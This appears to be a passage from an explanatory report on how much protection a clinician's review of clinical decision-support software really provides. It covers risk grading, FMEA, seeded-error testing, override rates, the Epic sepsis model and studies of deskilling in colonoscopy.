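The boundary between the second and third kinds is blurred. Alarms count as protective measures, but someone has to respond to them. In the study by Souza and colleagues, infusion pump users dismissed more than nine in ten soft-limit alerts, so a warning about an old creatinine result may protect patients much less than its rank suggests.

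According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a person overseeing a system can reduce risk only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. In fault B, the doctor can change the dose and wants the patient to recover. But if the screen does not show the sampling time, the doctor may not know that anything is wrong.

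Self-control includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. A doctor who has signed 200 correct doses in a row is in a similar position. If each of the four conditions held for 90% of orders, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 66%. The 90% is illustrative, since Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions by argument and did not measure how often people meet them.

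Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat human oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A risk assessment can create the same illusion when the maker writes "doctor reviews dose" next to a hazard and lowers the estimated probability of harm, although nothing has changed on the ward.

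Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which uses data from many cases over days or weeks. Detecting fault C, the dose that is 12% too low for one group, requires systemic oversight. The maker should therefore assume that the doctor at the bedside will catch none of these errors.

The clinician's check is still useful. A doctor may know that a patient has hardly passed urine since morning, which no laboratory result shows yet. The hospital should keep the check for such cases, even if the manufacturer credits it with very little protection in the risk assessment.

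### Grading risk before use

Regulators need a rough grade of a product's risk early on, because the grade determines how closely they examine it. In 2014 IMDRF proposed a grid that combines the patient's condition with the role of the software's information, and Category IV is the highest risk.

| Patient's condition | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives clinical management | Information informs clinical management |
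|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Information is classed as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on it immediately or soon. It is classed as driving management if it guides the next test or treatment, and as informing management if it only adds to what the clinician knows. The grid is a proposal that each country can adapt. For example, the Saudi regulator, SFDA, has based guidance on it without making it a requirement.

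The dosing tool helps a doctor use a drug safely, so it probably drives management. That would put it in category II for a serious infection and category III for a critical one. If the maker successfully argued that the tool only informs the doctor, it would drop one category in both cases. The maker would usually argue that a doctor reviews every dose, but that treats the review as a safeguard before anyone has shown that it works.

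IMDRF's 2025 document, which supplements the 2014 grid and also covers software built into hardware devices, addresses this problem. IMDRF recommends grading the risk before taking any controls into account, so the grade should reflect what a wrong dose could do if nobody stopped it. This is stricter than van Vroonhoven's advice for the detailed assessment, which warns against estimating a theoretical risk that ignores a control that is always part of the design. The two recommendations are compatible if "part of the design" covers only what the maker has built in, such as a block on old samples, and excludes the doctor's attention.

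The document also lists questions that the grid leaves out. Several of them concern the person who is supposed to do the checking:

- Does the user have enough time to review the basis for the output?
- Does the software allow people to do a task that they could not do before?
- Could frequent messages make users stop noticing them?
- Would a single wrong output be enough to cause harm, with nothing else in the way?

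A hospital can easily overlook a safeguard that the tool removes. If a pharmacist used to calculate cefepime doses and a junior doctor now gets them from the tool, the hospital has lost a separate calculation, and the doctor's check has to make up for it.

One of IMDRF's examples shows how little a clinician's check may cover. The software searches health records for adults with prediabetes and shows a clinician only the patients whose estimated risk is above a threshold. The clinician never sees the patients below the threshold, so the check cannot find those the software missed. IMDRF considers the risk fairly low because the decision is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find the condition.

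Other schemes combine the influence of a model's output with the consequence of an error. Influence is how much weight the output has compared with other evidence. A model's dose recommendation has less influence if a pharmacist also calculates the dose separately than if a doctor simply signs it, although the consequence of an overdose is the same. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses the level of risk to choose the form of supervision. For high and medium risks, a person reviews outputs as they arise (human-in-the-loop). For low risks, the system works on its own while a person monitors it and steps in if necessary.

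Matching supervision to risk is a sensible way to allocate people's time, but it can become circular. The scheme requires human review because the model has a lot of influence, but an assessor may then rate that influence as low because a human reviews the output. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review causes delays, which can be dangerous in an emergency. If nobody has time for a proper review, a high-risk system needs other controls or should not be used.

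### Hazard logs in English hospitals

The maker's assessment cannot cover everything that happens in a particular hospital. A maker does not know, for instance, that one hospital's laboratory takes six hours to report a creatinine result at weekends. England therefore has one standard for makers of health IT systems, DCB0129, and another for the hospitals and other organisations that use them, DCB0160.

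NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that, under DCB0129, the maker appoints a clinical safety officer and produces two documents. The hazard log lists what could go wrong and how the maker controls it, and the clinical safety case report sets out why the maker considers the system safe enough to use. These documents cover only risks to patients, whereas ISO 14971 also covers risks to users and the environment. A maker whose product is a medical device may therefore have to keep records for both standards.

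Hospitals can add their own steps. The *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) of TEWV, an NHS trust, covers choosing among control options, weighing clinical risks against benefits and maintaining the hazard log. For fault B, the hospital might add the slow weekend laboratory as a cause and, as a control, a telephone call from the laboratory when creatinine doubles.

The NHS template for the log has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". Safehand, a company that trains people in the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that users interpret these terms in many different ways. One hospital might treat the doctor's check as an existing control and rate the initial risk of fault B as medium, while another might leave the check out and rate the same risk as high. The first hospital could easily conclude that it needs no further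 controls, although its patients are no safer than the second's.

A clearer entry would list the doctor's check as a separate control, with its assumed detection rate and the evidence for it. If the hospital later found that doctors caught fewer errors than assumed, it could see at once which ratings to change.

According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the 2018 versions of both standards still apply, and health and care bodies must "have regard to" them. This legal duty is weaker than NHS England suggests when it calls the standards mandatory. A July 2025 change in the law allows a stricter duty to comply, and a February 2026 change allows the duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

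NHS England also held 11 focus groups with makers, hospitals and safety officers between January and July 2025. All wanted to keep mandatory requirements and identified gaps, including in AI governance. They also considered current enforcement of the standards too weak. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises the standards.

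### Multiplying severity, occurrence and detection

Some teams rank their hazards with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), one of several methods for analysing risk that engineers developed after the Second World War. A team lists each step of a process, the ways in which it can fail and the effects of each failure. It then scores every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the scores:

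priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. Suppose a team gives fault B a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 4. If the team thinks doctors will often miss the old creatinine, it might choose a detection score of 7, and the product of the three scores is 224. If it trusts the doctor's check, it might choose 2, and the product is 64.

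The priority number falls by 71% even though the tool, the laboratory and the ward have not changed. If the hospital deals first with failures above 100, fault B loses its priority because of one person's opinion of how well doctors will detect it. ISO 14971 has no separate score for detection, so the assessor must include the clinician's check in the estimate of probability. That does not prevent an optimistic guess, but a probability is easier to compare with evidence than a detection score of 2.

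The main objection to the priority number is that it multiplies scores that are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet it doubles the product. For example, fault B with the lower detection score gets 8 × 4 × 2 = 64. A minor display fault that happens often could also get 64 (2 × 8 × 4), although only fault B can put a patient in a coma.

The order of two failures can depend on how the team numbers the scale. Suppose one failure scores 8 × 2 × 4 = 64 and another scores 5 × 7 × 2 = 70, so the second ranks higher. If the team had numbered the first failure's severity level 9 instead of 8, that failure would score 72 and rank higher, though neither failure would be more or less dangerous than before.

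A detection score also hides differences that matter to patients. Two teams might both give a score of 2, one to a check that misses 5% of errors and the other to a check that misses 20%. Teams can reduce these problems by reviewing every severe failure, whatever its priority number, and by recording the detection rate behind each score.

FMEA has another weakness in a case like fault B, because it starts from individual failures. The laboratory and the tool both worked correctly, and the danger came from the timing. A team that goes through the components one by one could miss that danger. Van Vroonhoven stresses that makers should look for sequences and combinations of events.

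FMEA is still useful without multiplying the scores, because it makes people discuss each step of a process together. A nurse, for example, may know that blood samples from one ward often reach the laboratory late, which the programmer is unlikely to know.

### How much harm remains

An example with illustrative figures shows more clearly how much depends on the doctor. A hospital's dosing tool makes 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 100 (1%) are wrong. Automated checks stop 30 of these, so 70 reach a doctor. Of the wrong doses that reach patients, 10% cause serious harm.

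serious harms per year = 70 × (1 − detection rate) × 0.10

| Doctors' detection rate | Wrong doses reaching patients | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 7 |
| 50% | 35 | 3.5 |
| 83% | 11.9 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 0.35 |

If doctors stop half of the wrong doses, 3.5 patients a year suffer serious harm. If the maker assumes that doctors stop 95%, the estimate falls to 0.35, or about one patient every three years. This assumption alone makes the tool look ten times safer. If doctors stop only half, the automated checks would have to stop 93 of the 100 wrong doses, instead of 30, to achieve the same reduction.

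The 83% comes from Festor and colleagues' simulation with extreme doses, so it would be a generous assumption for outdated creatinine values on a busy ward.

The calculation also treats the automated checks and the doctor as independent, meaning that doctors would catch the same share of the errors that reach them with or without the software. That is doubtful, because errors that pass the software may also be harder for people to see. For example, a limit check stops a creatinine of 97 mg/dL, which most doctors would also notice, but lets through an outdated value of 1.1 mg/dL from the day before, which looks normal to doctors too.

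Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong doses are obvious and 60 are subtle, and doctors catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. The table compares two sets of automated checks that each stop 30 errors.

| | No automated checks | Checks stop 30 obvious errors | Checks stop 30 subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors reaching the doctor | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Errors the doctor catches | 54 | 27 | 45 |
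| Doctor's detection rate | 54% | 39% | 64% |
| Wrong doses reaching patients | 46 | 43 | 25 |
| Serious harms per year | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

When the software stops only obvious errors, it prevents very little harm, because doctors would have caught 27 of those 30 anyway. The doctors' detection rate also falls from 54% to 39%, although they are just as careful. A maker who measured 54% in a test without the automated checks and then used that figure for the finished product would expect about 3.2 serious harms a year, when the correct estimate is 4.3.

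Checks that stop subtle errors, such as a limit on the age of the blood sample, do much better. Makers should therefore choose automated checks partly by what doctors tend to miss, not only by how many errors the checks stop.

Subtle errors may also be less harmful on average. A dose that is slightly too high is less likely to cause a seizure than a tenfold overdose, so the 10% figure could be too high for the errors that remain. But fault B shows that an error can be both subtle and dangerous, so the maker would need separate estimates for different kinds of error.

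A pharmacist's review adds another check, with the same difficulty. If the pharmacist also caught half the errors independently, the 3.5 harms would fall to 1.75. If the pharmacist looked at the same screen with the same old creatinine result, the real reduction could be close to zero.

The calculation leaves out the harm from correct doses that doctors wrongly reject. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a control introduces new risks, so a manufacturer that credits the doctor with catching errors should also estimate how many of the 9,900 correct doses the doctor will change.

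A cautious maker would first calculate the harm assuming that clinicians detect none of the tool's errors, then with the lowest detection rate that the evidence makes plausible. If the risk is acceptable only if clinicians detect 95% of errors, the maker should improve the design or restrict the tool's use.

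## How the check is tested before and after a system is introduced

The lowest plausible detection rate has to come from a test of the check itself. Most evaluations of decision-support systems measure something else, and a good result in one of them is easily mistaken for evidence that the check has a high detection rate.

### Three questions and the studies that answer them

Tests can separately measure how often the system is right, how well clinicians do when they work with it, and what share of its wrong outputs they stop. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for sudden kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened patients' outcomes in real use. A tool that is right more often than doctors may also improve care on average even if they stop almost none of its errors.

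Gaube and colleagues similarly separate the last two questions. In error detection, a person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either alone, is harder to achieve because the person must also avoid overriding good outputs.

| Type of study | What researchers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Run the system on current patients without showing clinicians the output | How accurate the system is on the hospital's own data |
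| Usability test | Watch typical users work through tasks, usually simulated ones | Whether users can find and understand the information they need |
| Small live study | Let a few clinicians use the system under close observation | Early evidence on clinicians and system together |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients, clinicians or wards by chance to work with or without the system | Whether care or outcomes improve |
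| Seeded-error test | Hide deliberately wrong outputs among correct ones | What share of wrong outputs clinicians stop |

A silent trial of the dosing tool could expose fault B, the outdated creatinine. For each patient, the hospital would compare the creatinine value the tool used with the newest one in the record. But since no doctor sees the doses, the trial cannot show whether doctors would have noticed the fault.

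Under IEC 62366-1, the international standard for medical device usability, makers test the finished interface with representative users, concentrating on tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. The test can measure whether doctors notice wrong doses only if it includes some. If every dose is correct, the maker may learn that doctors can find the sampling time when asked, but not that they would look for it unprompted.

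DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a reporting guideline for small live studies. It lists what researchers should report, including the errors that occurred and how far users agreed with the system. A study can follow it fully and still include too few wrong outputs to estimate how often the check catches them.

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether a system helps patients, but when errors are rare, a trial includes too few to measure precisely how often doctors catch them. Suppose a trial includes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and doctors stop 7 of the 10. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate then runs from about 35% to 93%. The researchers would also have to find all 10 wrong recommendations, including those that nobody questioned.

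### Seeding errors, step by step

In a seeded-error test, researchers introduce the errors themselves, so they know which outputs are wrong. They start by choosing errors from each class that matters. For the dosing tool, these could include a misread unit, an outdated creatinine value and a missing warning. They can leave out fault C, the dose that is 12% too low for one group, because no doctor could recognise it in a single patient. But they have to report its detection rate as zero instead of dropping it from the average.

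The detection rate measured in a test depends on the mix of errors. If doctors catch 95% of unit errors and 40% of outdated values, a test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 67.5%. If nine in ten errors on the ward are outdated values and the rest are unit errors, the rate there is 45.5%. Researchers should report the detection rate for each class separately and weight any overall figure by how common each class is in practice.

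The next step is to write the test cases. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes matched pairs for testing chatbots on chemistry problems. Each pair is a verified case and a copy with exactly one fact changed, so any difference in the chatbot's response can be attributed to that fact. Such pairs are hard to write. In her pilot, three of the five altered cases changed more than the intended detail. Specialists should also confirm that the correct cases are correct and the wrong ones believable. Festor and colleagues piloted their scenarios with intensive care specialists who were not participants in the study.

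The researchers then mix the errors with correct outputs in random order, and no doctor sees both versions of a pair. They normally run the test in a simulation or a copy of the record system, where a missed error cannot hurt anyone. Festor and colleagues always began with a safe recommendation to build some trust, and told the doctors only afterwards that the advice was invented.

For each output, the researchers record whether the doctor accepted it, changed it, held it back or asked for help. From this they calculate the detection and false-rejection rates. If the test had no correct outputs, a doctor who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

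Testers should also record whether the doctor arrived at the right answer. In Lavinda's pilot, ChatGPT eventually identified a wrong unit but kept a conclusion that no longer followed from the corrected amount. A doctor could similarly notice that a creatinine result is out of date and still choose the wrong dose.

### What 59 caught errors prove

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because doctors who miss a few errors in every hundred could be lucky in a short test. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n independent errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

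upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeded errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Doctors who miss 5% of errors would catch all 59 in a test slightly less than 5% of the time. A perfect score is therefore reasonable evidence that the miss rate is below 5% for errors like those in the test. One miss among the 59 raises the upper bound on the miss rate to 7.8%, and the team would need a test of 93 errors with only one miss to bring it below 5%.

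A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a check is reliable. The fixed rules in DiaSentinel, the diabetes system described earlier, found all 12 inserted errors, but that result is still compatible with a true miss rate of about one in five. If a test spreads 59 errors over five classes, each class has only about 12, so a perfect score leaves the same uncertainty about each class.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If one doctor catches all 59, the hospital has learned only about that doctor. Showing three errors each to 20 doctors is better, but each doctor's results will still tend to resemble each other, so the true bound is somewhat higher than the formula gives.

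False rejection is easier to estimate because a test includes many more correct outputs than incorrect ones. If doctors discard 54 of 541 correct outputs, the rate is 10%, with a confidence interval from about 7.5% to 12.5%.

### Why frequent errors flatter the result

Seeded errors are usually much more common than real errors on a ward, as they were in the experiments described earlier, and this may make doctors more alert during testing. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it is rare.

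Lavinda's pilot shows that a hint can help a chatbot find errors. ChatGPT found three of the five alterations when given a neutral request. It found the other two after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong with the results, but not what. Doctors who know they are taking part in a test of wrong advice have received a similar hint.

Doctors who reject advice are also more often right when unsafe advice is common. In Festor and colleagues' simulation, a third of the advice was unsafe, and about six in ten of the recommendations that doctors stopped were unsafe. If only 1% of the advice were unsafe and the doctors' detection and false-rejection rates stayed the same, they would stop about 8 unsafe and 287 safe recommendations in every 1,000, so only about one stop in 36 would be justified. Doctors who found that their doubts were nearly always unfounded would probably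 start to doubt less. They would then wrongly reject fewer safe recommendations but also catch fewer unsafe ones.

Testers can seed errors as rarely as they occur in practice, but this requires many outputs. If 1% of outputs contain an error, a test with 59 errors needs 5,900 outputs. A smaller test can seed the same errors at two frequencies, such as 30% and 5%, and measure how far detection drops. The lower detection rate is then the better guide, though it may still overestimate detection on a ward.

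Airports test screeners during ordinary work by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, then telling the screener that it was a test. A hospital could plant wrong doses in a dosing tool in the same way only if a safeguard reliably stopped them before they became orders. If that safeguard failed, a real patient could be harmed, so a simulation is safer for dangerous drugs.

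### Reading override rates

Once the system is in use, the easiest thing to count is how often doctors override it. This rate combines two kinds of rejection:

override rate = error rate × detection rate + correct-output rate × false-rejection rate

The hospital knows only the left-hand side. In the invented example below, two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
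|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 60 of 950 | 95 of 950 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% |

Wards A and B have the same override rate, but the check on ward A is fairly good, while the doctors on ward B do no better than if they rejected recommendations at random.

When doctors often override a system's advice, they may be catching the errors of a bad system or discarding the advice of a good one. If they rarely override it, there may be few errors to catch, or they may be accepting the advice without checking it. Setting a target for the override rate would therefore be a mistake, because doctors can meet it without checking any better.

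Changes in the override rate are more informative than the rate itself. If overrides on one ward double within a week, someone should check the connection to the laboratory. If doctors raise the proposed dose much more often than they lower it, the tool may be calculating doses that are too low.

To learn more, the hospital has to review individual cases. It usually starts with the overrides because they are easy to find, but the missed errors are among the recommendations that doctors accepted. On ward A, 10 of the 900 accepted recommendations were wrong, so a reviewer who checked 100 of them at random would find about one error.

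For fault B, a computer can list every cefepime recommendation that used an old creatinine result when a newer one was already available, then check whether the doctor changed the dose. This would give the hospital a real detection rate for one important error without seeding any errors.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure that became visible only in pooled data is that of a sepsis warning system from Epic Systems, a US maker of health record software. Hundreds of US hospitals had introduced the system, which calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

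*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it flagged 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

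Clinicians could hardly have worked this out from their own patients. Every sepsis warning system raises false alarms. The chance that eight alerts in a row are false is 36% if 12% of alerts are right, and 10% if 25% are right. When the system missed a case, the patient looked like any other without an alert, and the doctor diagnosed sepsis from other signs.

An alert that comes after a doctor has recognised the problem seems correct but adds nothing, so late alerts can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, explains there that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore partly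 learned to predict what clinicians had already recognised. When Singh's team excluded scores from after the intervention, the AUC fell to 0.63.

These results are for an older version of the Epic sepsis model. Other evaluations of that version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which is trained on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

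Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The old version kept running silently, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

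It still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another site's threshold could miss far more cases than expected. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 healthcare organisations still using the first version.

Wong and colleagues' 2026 study also shows why accuracy is harder to measure once a system is in use. Their definition of sepsis required orders for a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the patient may then count as a correctly predicted sepsis case. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large distortion unlikely. A silent trial before introduction avoids the problem because staff don't see the alerts. The four health systems could not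 run both versions silently because they already depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Finding fault C in pooled data

Fault C is a much smaller error than the sepsis model's. Suppose the hospital wants to detect it from the drug's level in the blood. Patients' bodies handle the drug differently, so the example assumes that correctly dosed patients' levels vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 25%. It also assumes that a dose 12% too low lowers the level by 12% on average.

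In a single patient, the error is about half a standard deviation (12/25). About 32 in 100 correctly dosed patients would have a level at least that far below what was expected, so a doctor who saw such a level would have no reason to suspect the tool.

The average of many patients varies much less. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients:

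standard error for 100 patients = 25% / √100 = 2.5%

The 12% error is now 4.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce an average that low less than once in a million times.

If the hospital investigates whenever the average is at least three standard errors from the expected value, it has about an 80% chance of detecting the fault after 64 patients from the affected group, so it does not need to wait for 100.

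The calculation works only if the hospital analyses the affected patients separately. If they make up a fifth of all patients on the drug, the average error over everyone is 2.4%. In a sample of 100 from the whole group, that is about one standard error and looks like chance. In a sample of 500, it is still only about 2.1 standard errors, although the error in the 100 affected patients among them would be 4.8 standard errors if they were analysed alone.

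Looking at many groups separately causes false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a limit of two standard errors, there is about a 60% chance that at least one group exceeds the limit when nothing is wrong. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance is about 5%.

The expected level must also come from a source that does not share the tool's error. If the hospital calculated it from the tool's own faulty estimate of clearance, the error could cancel out in the comparison. Including more patients would not help, because that reduces random variation but does not correct an error in the expected level.

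In Gaube and colleagues' example of software that checks brain scans for bleeding, a senior radiologist audits decisions and clinical safety officers watch for changes in the system's performance. A small hospital may see too few patients in each group to do the analysis alone, in which case it would have to pool its data with other hospitals or leave the analysis to the software's maker.

### Incident reports and what regulators are doing

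Incident reporting starts with a single case. Someone notices that a patient was harmed or nearly harmed and reports it to the hospital, and the report may go on to the maker and the regulator. This suits rare, striking events such as fault A, where one report of a creatinine of 97 mg/dL can lead the maker to find a unit error that affects every hospital with the same connection.

Reports are a poor way to measure how often errors occur, and Fault C would probably not be reported at all. Staff report only what they recognise, and a busy doctor who corrects a wrong dose may not report it. Three reports in a year also mean little unless the hospital knows whether the tool made 300 recommendations or 30,000.

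In the United States, makers of regulated devices must report certain malfunctions to the FDA, as well as deaths and serious injuries that their product may have caused or contributed to. Makers of decision-support software that is exempt from device regulation don't have this duty, so the FDA may receive the fewest reports about the products whose safety depends most on the clinician's review.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires manufacturers to report a serious incident within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and serious threats to public health. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefits and risks. This second rule requires them to look at pooled data, but those data include only incidents that someone has noticed.

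Regulators have begun to pay more attention to performance in everyday use. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices after introduction, including how to detect a decline. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but the EU has postponed this duty for medical devices. These measures mostly concern the product, so a maker could monitor its software's accuracy closely and still not know how many wrong outputs doctors stop.

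### Whether the ability to check fades

A detection rate measured before a system is introduced may not last, because doctors who rely on the system every day get less practice at the task they are supposed to check. The most direct evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software's introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

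The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to the software was still associated with finding fewer adenomas after adjusting for the patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination was practically unchanged.

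The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. Workload is another. The doctors did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The second figure includes colonoscopies done with the software but not the first 100 at each centre, which Budzyń and colleagues left out. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that the software alone was responsible.

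A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
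|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but there was no clear sign that they had learned to find more without it.

The two studies may not contradict each other. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval overlaps with the Polish one, 0.53 to 0.89, so a modest loss remains possible. The Norwegian trial had no separate comparison group, and three of its less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The studies also used different products and measures, which makes their results harder to compare.

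Neither study tested whether doctors noticed the software's mistakes. A doctor who finds fewer growths without help will probably also find fewer of those the software overlooks. This inference is even weaker for the dosing tool, because catching fault B means opening a laboratory record, which depends more on habit than on visual skill. A hospital could find out by repeating the seeded-error test every year with new cases and comparing doctors who use the tool daily with those who rarely do.
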